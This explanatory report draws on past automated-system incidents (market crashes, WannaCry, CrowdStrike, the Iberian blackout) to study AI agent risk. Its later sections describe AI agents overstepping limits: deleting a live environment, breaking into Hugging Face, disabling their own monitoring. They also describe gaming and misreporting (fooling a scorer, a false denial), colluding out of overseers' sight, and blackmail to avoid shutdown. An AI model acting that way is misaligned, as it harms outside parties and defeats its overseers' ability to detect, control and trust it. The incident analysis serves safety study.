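A system can also move prices without placing any orders, by spreading false news. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell almost 1% in about three minutes, a loss of roughly $136 billion in market value. Programs that read headlines and trade on them probably did some of the early selling. The news agency and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

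In April 2025 a false report pushed share prices up. They had been falling since President Donald Trump announced new tariffs on most countries. On 7 April one of his advisers, Kevin Hassett, avoided a television interviewer's question about whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Social media posts turned this into a claim that Trump was considering one for every country except China, and the business channel CNBC repeated it on air. The S&P 500 had fallen as much as 4.7% that morning but jumped to 3.4% above its previous close. The White House called the report "fake news", and the gains soon disappeared.

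The 2025 rumour of a tariff pause doesn't seem to have required any hacking. It was believable because investors were already hoping for a pause, and two days later Trump announced a real one for most countries. As in a military crisis, real events provided the context that allowed one misleading sentence to move markets.

People quickly stopped believing both reports because the White House could contradict them. A false claim that a bank was about to run out of money would be harder to disprove, since depositors might expect the bank to deny it even if it were true.

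### What would differ with a misaligned agent

None of the programs in these cases was a modern AI agent, and there seems to be no well-documented case of such agents causing a market-wide crash. Simulated markets are better than these cases for studying whether AI traders would act alike and make a fall in prices worse.

Markets also recover more easily than most institutions. The companies whose shares fell in 2010 had the same factories, staff and customers as before, so investors had good reason to buy again once they trusted the prices. Exchanges could also cancel the most extreme trades, although this helped Knight much less because they cancelled its trades in only six of the 154 stocks. A hospital that loses its records, or an army that has fired a missile, has no similar way to undo what happened.

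The direct losses were also fairly small by the standard of mass harm. Knight lost less than half the $1 billion threshold in California's law. The $1 trillion drop in 2010 was a fall in market value, and most of it was soon recovered, although some investors sold at the bottom and lost real money. Nobody died in any of these incidents, and they are weak evidence of what would happen if a market crash coincided with a military crisis or a failure of the payment system.

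The biggest difference from a misaligned AI is that nothing in the Knight or Citigroup cases was working to keep the fault going. Knight's servers could not reconnect themselves, and Citigroup's program stopped when the trader cancelled the order. A misaligned agent might respond to a block by splitting a large order into smaller ones that stay below the limit. It might do this simply because it was instructed to complete the sale by the end of the day. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return, but it might have helped much less if an agent had cancelled its orders whenever trading stopped and started selling again whenever trading resumed.

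Sarao is the closest historical example of an opponent who kept going. The CFTC says he tried to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times between April 2010 and April 2015, when police arrested him. He wanted to make money, not cause a crash, so he had good reason to keep the market working. But he continued for almost five years after the flash crash of May 2010, the most closely investigated afternoon in the market's history, even though the exchange had a record of every order he placed.

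## Cyber incidents and failures of automated infrastructure

Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades after the flash crash of 2010, but staff have to repair or restart equipment after a computer crash or a blackout. Stopping the cause of such a failure may therefore prevent only a small part of the harm.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers on a network. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the program to use so little computing time that it would not disturb anyone's work.

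The program usually avoided machines that already had a copy, but Morris set it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine, and they piled up until computers slowed down or crashed.

Much depended on this guess. Suppose every machine already has a copy, and each copy tries to spread seven times an hour. One attempt in seven succeeds, so the number of copies at least doubles every hour, even with no new machines to infect. If each copy tried only seven times a week, and people removed the copies by restarting every machine weekly, the number would stay about level. The spreading rates here are invented, but the one-in-seven ratio is real, restarts did remove the program, and people typically restarted machines every week or two. Most spreading faults slow down when they run out of machines, but this one kept adding copies to machines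 it had already infected, which made them worse.

GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) dates the first reports to 9 p.m. Eastern time that night. Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 was reportedly extrapolated from an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

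When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend sent anonymous instructions for removing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Many sites had also disconnected to protect themselves. This worked in the short run, but GAO found that it made news of the fixes harder to spread. The programmer Eric Allman recalled in Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* that this was why "it took longer to get everyone back up". Users also didn't know where to report the problem, and Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice and had no expert on site to judge it.

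Researchers at Berkeley posted fixes for both main software flaws by late on 3 November, and most sites had removed the worm by the following evening. The worm destroyed no files. The Harvard researcher estimated the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million.

### WannaCry and hospitals that disconnected themselves

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks people's files and demands payment to unlock them. On 12 May 2017 it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), although the NHS was not a specific target.

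*Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives a timeline. The first NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, reported problems late that morning. The emergency team at NHS England, the national body, heard about them at 1:06 p.m. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and took charge of the response at 6:45 p.m. It had not been clear who should lead, because the NHS had never rehearsed for a national cyberattack.

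By then WannaCry had probably stopped locking new machines. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), by the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, describes how he came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. and obtained a copy of the program. He noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered the address to track infections. He did not know that WannaCry was written to shut down if the address replied. At about 6:30 p.m. a colleague told him, wrongly, that registering the address had caused the program to lock everyone's files. When he ran the program again on a test machine, he learned that the registration had stopped it.

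Stopping WannaCry took less luck than this story suggests. Hutchins had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year as part of his job, and Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that somebody was bound to register this one. It was lucky, though, that WannaCry could be stopped this way at all. Three days later, a modified version was circulating with a new address. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company's researchers registered the new address while infected machines were trying to contact it about once a second.

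WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts but locked computers at only 34. Some of the other 46 had received no early advice from national bodies, so they shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Some disconnected from the national NHS network. Others could not get records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust that had shut down. Trusts without email then had trouble receiving advice, and staff used phones and WhatsApp instead.

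Not all 46 trusts can be counted as overreacting, because some had a few infected devices and WannaCry might have reached others if they had stayed connected. Faster instructions from central NHS bodies could still have spared some of them disruption, particularly after the spread had stopped.

NHS England estimated that trusts cancelled about 19,000 appointments. At least 139 patients had an urgent referral for possible cancer cancelled, and five trusts had to divert emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

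The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* puts the cost at £20 million during the week of the attack and a further £72 million, all for IT work, in the following weeks. At least 78% of the estimated cost therefore came after the spread had stopped. The estimate is rough because the department had little data and based the IT costs on assumptions about how much extra staff time each organisation needed.

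### NotPetya and the question of blame

In June 2017 another destructive program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but it was mainly meant to disrupt. The Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia* says NotPetya interrupted banking, power, airports and metro services in Ukraine. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), the security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

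The remaining 20% was still very expensive. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. Security Affairs' *UK Foreign Office Minister blames Russia for NotPetya massive ransomware attack* reports that Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Estimates of the total cost to companies exceed $1.2 billion, above the $1 billion threshold in California's law. The attacker targeted Ukraine but could not keep the damage there, because international companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks.

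The British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military on 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Russia denied responsibility. Security Management's *U.S. Charges Russian Hackers in Most Destructive Cyberattack in History* reports that American prosecutors charged six named Russians only in October 2020. Investigators had probably reached their conclusions earlier, since governments choose when to accuse another state and have political reasons to wait.

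Governments eventually named the obvious suspect, Russia. If a misaligned agent had done the same damage in Ukraine in 2017, Russia would have been just as obvious a suspect, and its denial would have sounded the same. Investigators had the months they needed because Ukraine's allies did not have to decide on a military response that week.

### A security update that crashed computers

CrowdStrike sells software that watches companies' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March when releasing it. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

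Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they restarted, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* explains that IT staff needed physical access to fix them. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows software was back online by the afternoon of 29 July, California time, almost 11 days after the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. The figure does not measure how long customers took to deal with the effects on their own work. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*, but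 Delta was seeking damages and so had a reason to estimate high.

A safeguard caused this common-cause failure. Security software needs deep access to a computer and fast updates to keep up with attackers, and both made the mistake worse. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines it eventually reached and waited for problems to appear, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of about 8.5 million.

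### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds and that more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) identifies no single root cause, and the causes it lists include no sign of an attack.

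The immediate problem was high voltage. Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. They also disconnect automatically if the voltage gets high enough to damage their equipment. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more plants disconnect.

At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada. Two larger groups of plants followed within 20 seconds. Together the three groups had been supplying about 2,000 megawatts, or roughly 8% of Spain's total load, which Digital Substation gives as 25,638 megawatts. By 12:33:21, the main lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

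Several decisions had left little room for error. Spain allowed its high-voltage grid to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, but generators could switch off at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Many protection settings did not match the rules or the needs of the grid, and many wind and solar plants had fixed settings that did not respond to changes in voltage.

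The operators' earlier actions also contributed. Shortly before the blackout they had damped unusual oscillations in the grid, but the measures they used raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage, because the voltage was too low during the oscillations. By 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch on the rest manually and ran out of time. The automatic emergency plans started, but they work by cutting off customers, which helps when there is too little generation and could not correct the excess voltage.

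Each disconnection could have made sense for the plant concerned, since damaged equipment might have taken months to replace. The same kind of protection probably also limited the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), once Spain had separated from France, the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance apart from a small area of France near the border. Disconnecting can therefore spread a failure or contain it, depending on how the rest of the grid relied on the disconnected part.

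Portugal regained power at 12:22 a.m. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reports that all its substations had power by 4 a.m. and that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. Heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that this was considered very fast for a blackout of that size.

### An AI coding agent at Amazon

In December 2025 an AI agent was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. As The Decoder summarises their account, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

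Amazon blames its own staff for the outage. A spokesperson told CRN, for its article *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reproduces a statement in which Amazon calls the outage "an extremely limited event" that affected one tool for tracking costs in one of 39 regions.

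The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December* reports that, according to employees, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

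These accounts are compatible, since the agent may have chosen a destructive way to do its job and the wrong permissions may have allowed it. A person with the same permissions could have made the same choice. The harm was small compared with that of a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025, which took many companies' services offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software.

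### How long each stage took

The table compares how long people took to detect each problem, stop it and recover from it. Times for WannaCry start from the first signs of the attack anywhere in the world, at about 9 a.m. British time.

| Incident | Detect | Stop | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About an hour or less | About a day, when the main fixes were available | About two days at most sites |
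| WannaCry in the NHS, 2017 | 2 to 4 hours | 6 to 9 hours | One week for the emergency response, and until June or July for IT work |
| NotPetya, 2017 | The same day | No central stop | Up to two months at one manufacturer |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Less than 78 minutes | 78 minutes | Almost 11 days for about 99% of machines |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Voltage began to vary two hours before, but the final cascade took seconds | Nobody stopped it before the collapse | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 to 18 in Spain |
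| AWS and Kiro, 2025 | Not public | Not public | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |

CrowdStrike's faulty update was live for only about 0.5% of the time that its customers' machines took to recover. But a fast stop still matters a great deal, because it determines how many machines need repair. Suppose N machines fail at about the same time and staff repair k of them a day. The last machine is back after N/k days, and the average machine is out of use for half that time. The total loss, in machine-days, is

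L = N² / 2k

If 8.5 million machines fail and staff repair 850,000 a day, the repairs take ten days and the loss is 42.5 million machine-days. If CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update sooner and only half as many machines had failed, the loss would have been about 10.6 million machine-days, a quarter as much. Doubling the number of repairs per day would only have halved the original loss. The real numbers would differ, since staff fix the easiest and most important machines first. But whenever repair staff are scarce, stopping early both reduces the number of machines that fail and shortens the average wait for repair.

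### What would change with an agent that adapts

Some of these lessons apply no matter what caused the incident. An NHS trust that hears about a spreading attack and gets no advice has the same reason to disconnect whether the cause is ransomware or an AI agent. Similarly, a power plant's protection system responds to high voltage regardless of what caused it.

The cases are weaker evidence about how long an AI incident would last. Every copy of WannaCry had the same instructions, so one web address could stop them all. An AI agent that met an obstacle might try another method, and several agents might each try a different one. People had to adapt WannaCry, and the version that appeared three days later still had a kill switch that researchers could use. A capable agent might adapt within minutes, though an unreliable one might make mistakes that gave it away.

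Detection could also be slower. Morris's worm was easy to notice because it crashed computers, but experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have stayed hidden for weeks while it changed information in people's files. An agent trying to avoid attention would have a reason to copy itself less and leave machines working. The detection times in the table are therefore a better guide to accidents in which the agent has no reason to hide, as when Kiro reportedly deleted a live system to finish a task, than to deliberate concealment.

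Repair might take longer as well. CrowdStrike's customers had the same fault on millions of machines, so one set of instructions worked for most of them. An agent could make different changes on each machine, only some of them harmful. Responders who could not tell which changes were harmful might have to rebuild every machine, as Maersk did with its 45,000 PCs.

An AI agent could be easier to stop than a worm in one respect. Morris's program was small enough to run on the machines it infected, but the most capable AI models need specialised hardware, and most agents reach them through a developer's servers. The developer could stop such an agent by cutting off its access to the model, although any programs it had already left running would continue. This would not work against an agent using a model that anyone can download, as long as the agent could find suitable hardware.

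## AI agents that acted without permission in 2025 and 2026

The Amazon outage of December 2025 affected only Amazon and its customers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that it was responsible. This is the best-documented case of AI agents attacking an outsider without a person directing them, because the victim, the developer and independent researchers all published accounts.

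### The warnings OpenAI had

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be very persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI intended to keep all the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

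According to OpenAI's technical report, staff noticed part of the problem three times before the break-in. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the service this way and also saw forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

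Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents crashed the internal service. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Others in the company had known about it for over a month.

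Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and they soon had a new message board. On 11 July they began taking confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems. Staff investigating the alert found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

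| Signal | Who received it | What followed | Time until the break-in on 11 July | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden communication and internet access, about 26 May | An internal team | Leaders handling the July outage remained unaware of the message board | 46 days | 54 days |
| Security alert, 27 June | On-call staff | They let the test continue | 14 days | 22 days |
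| Investigation of the outage, 5 July | Incident responders | They repaired the service, and testing resumed | 6 days | 14 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | The public, including OpenAI | OpenAI asked about its own data | Already over | 3 days |
| Security alert, 19 July | Incident responders | They investigated and began stopping the tests | Already over | 5 hours 34 minutes |

### Who could have stopped the agents

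OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any point, but did not know about the attack. Hugging Face detected the attack but could only lock the agents out of its own systems, which took about two days, over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue looks like the clearest missed chance, because responders already knew which test was responsible. It may have been harder to judge at the time, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack and signs of hacking could have looked like the test working as intended. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but doesn't explain in its report why the on-call staff thought the test could continue.

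OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve that version, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well it would catch unfamiliar misbehaviour.

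The harm continued after the alert on 19 July. Within three hours of the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They then gained control of more machines before responders began stopping the tests.

Part of the attack had already ended early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The cause remains unclear, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with Redwood Research, suggests that some outside process ended their runs unexpectedly. If these agents had kept going, the attack might have gone further before Hugging Face cut off access.

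Nobody could identify the attacker for nine days. Hugging Face recognised that an AI system had carried out the attack but did not know which model it used, and reported the incident to law enforcement. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so Hugging Face used a downloadable Chinese model instead.

The two companies identified the source by comparing the stolen credentials. Rival armies would be much less willing to share such evidence, and in a crisis their leaders might have to decide how to respond within hours. If the agents had broken into a military network instead, even an honest developer might not have been able to explain the intrusion in time.

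### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes four patterns of misbehaviour: cheating, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Training had strengthened the cheating. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded the agent for doing so.

The role of persistence is easiest to measure. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board.

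In one case where agents adopted each other's goals, an agent paused because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research found a less direct motive. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

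Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

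OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack did not raise their scores.

This fits the idea of overstepping without a plan for power, but the agents did more than pursue their own tasks. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail, because the results would help other agents cheat. Of the 100 agents, 66 also showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared computing resources. This shows that a group of agents can start accumulating access that no single task requires, though none of it amounts to a bid for lasting control.

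The agents also gave humans no warning, and only three to six considered reporting the activity. METR found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One that continued wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Developers therefore cannot assume that agents will report each other's misbehaviour, even when some of them object to it.

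The records were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which weakens the findings because agents using that model had joined the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. About 7% of the records also contained actions that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but more careful ones would have been harder to notice.

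### Whether "misaligned" is the right word

OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, though it describes the circumstances as rare and unexpected. Although OpenAI gave the agents a hacking test and removed safeguards, the instructions allowed them to attack only an assigned target in a specified way, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. The behaviour therefore fits even Google DeepMind's narrower definition, which requires a system to act knowingly against its developer's intent.

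The public criticism was mostly about responsibility. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was mainly public relations and secondarily an admission of fault. He also noted that hacking law depends on whether someone acted knowingly, which is unclear when a company's agent chooses the target.

Calling agents misaligned can distract from the people who let a test continue, whereas Amazon's account of its December outage distracted from the agent.

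### Other intrusions and interference with monitoring

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the experimental model in the Hugging Face case had escaped from restricted test environments on earlier occasions, without entering another company's systems. Anthropic's Mythos model had also gained forbidden internet access during a safety test and used it to email a researcher about a task.

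Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Such intrusions are therefore not unique to one company's training methods. But all three companies test their models' hacking abilities, and agents doing ordinary office work may be much less likely to break into systems.

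In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay matters more here than the damage, because officials who found such an intrusion in June would have had no explanation from OpenAI for at least two months. Health records are a plausible target for foreign spies, so the officials might reasonably have suspected another state. Australia was not in a military crisis, and the incident did not become one, so it cannot show how a government would react during one.

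Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency, ASD (2026), described a much smaller case in which a user asked an AI assistant to make a gym booking. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had not approved either action.

Two later cases affected the systems meant to catch such behaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

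These incidents may have harmful effects even if their cause was harmless. If an agent can change the monitoring, the same mistake can both cause harm and hide it, which is a common-cause failure. The false denial is also a problem because responders may waste time if they rely on an agent's account of what it did. OpenAI discovered both cases, but two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

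### How much damage the agents did

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private collections of code and took some private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the AI models and data it offers to the public. OpenAI reported that its own customers' data was unaffected. The agents also used users' accounts on four other services, but OpenAI saw no wider effect on those services.

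Their conduct resembles the unsupervised cyberattack described in California's Senate Bill 53, but the reported harm is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. None of the other incidents led to reported deaths or widespread disruption either.

The damage at Hugging Face was limited partly because the agents were looking for information about a test. They had enough access to do more damage. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, although it continued to use stolen credentials. An agent that had to delete files or disable a service to finish its task could have caused much more disruption with the same access.

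The victim also mattered, because Hugging Face had specialists who could contain the attack and no reason to retaliate. A hospital might have had to disconnect its network, as NHS trusts did during WannaCry. The incident therefore supports the early steps of the feared chain of events, in which an agent oversteps and its developer is slow to notice, but it gives no evidence about the reactions that would turn an intrusion into mass harm.

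OpenAI's reaction set back its work but did not spread the harm. It shut down the experimental model, paused some training and delayed its next model, Astra. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These measures show that a developer can accept substantial setbacks, although OpenAI did so only after it had found its agents inside another company.

### How incidents enter the public record

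METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count combines very different behaviour, some of which, such as faking a result, may harm nobody outside the company. It can't be converted into a rate, because nobody has published how many tasks agents completed in the same period or how thoroughly companies checked them.

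Cases reach the public by several routes. Hugging Face announced the attack on itself before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. Employees told the Financial Times about the agent at Amazon, and ASD learned of the gym case from news coverage. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases. An incident that stays inside a company may never become public unless the company or an employee reveals it.

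Disclosure dates can also give a false impression of a trend. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used new methods to search millions of old records. Some of the apparent rise in incidents during the summer and autumn must come from companies searching more thoroughly and disclosing more of what they find.

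Selective disclosure can distort the mix of publicly known cases as well as their number. Suppose that agents cause 1,000 minor internal incidents and 10 intrusions into other organisations. If companies notice 20% of the minor incidents and disclose a quarter of those, 50 become public. If someone notices 90% of the intrusions and discloses 80% of those, about 7 become public. Intrusions would then be about 13% of public cases, although they were only 1% of all incidents.

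Fear of lawsuits could have the opposite effect. If only 10% of the noticed intrusions became public, the public record would probably include just one, which would make up about 2% of its cases. All these figures are invented, but they show why we cannot use the public cases to estimate how often an agent's mistake becomes serious.

A developer also influences what outsiders learn about a case it has admitted. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after the announcement. It left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on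 rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI and METR agreed on which questions the independent review would cover. The review excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so the 27 June decision has had no comparable outside review. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where its report notes otherwise. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis but no payment.

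The investigators also worried that harsh treatment might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who depends on a company's permission has a reason to be gentle that an investigator with legal powers would not have.

State investigations may soon force some disclosure. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. Those documents could reveal why staff let the test continue in June. But attorneys general can only investigate incidents they know about, and they learned of this one because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI admitted its part.

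## Experiments with AI agents, simulated wars and simulated markets

Unlike incident reports, experiments can show how often AI agents break rules, because researchers know how many times they ran each test. But the tests are artificial, and small design choices can greatly change the results.

### How often agents overstep

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models as agents in simulated companies. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a summary of the results. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes turned to blackmail, corporate espionage or actions that could lead to someone's death when their goals required it. At least one model from each major developer tested did something of this kind. In the best-known case, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown. The study shows that models can behave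 this way, but not how often they would in ordinary work, because the researchers built situations in which harmful actions served the agent's goal.

In those tests the agents worked against a company with legitimate interests. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested agents working for a company whose interests conflict with the law. It reports that the agents covered up fraud and violent crime, so an agent can be loyal to its employer and still be dangerous to other people.

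Newer tests check for smaller violations in everyday tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

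OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The low figures are imprecise. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so if each scenario had one variant, each model completed 125 runs and Astra cheated in only one. A true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 4.4% could plausibly produce that result. Astra clearly cheated less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash in this test, but the gap between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, may be due to chance.

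Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, which it defined as any action that went outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited. An AI monitor read the records and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its results as minimum estimates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, much as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

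Developers can reduce this behaviour, at least in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and five months later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Some of that improvement may be limited to tests, because Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models. When Anthropic released the 5.1 models, it had already written that incidents during cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty.

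### What a rate of 1% means at scale

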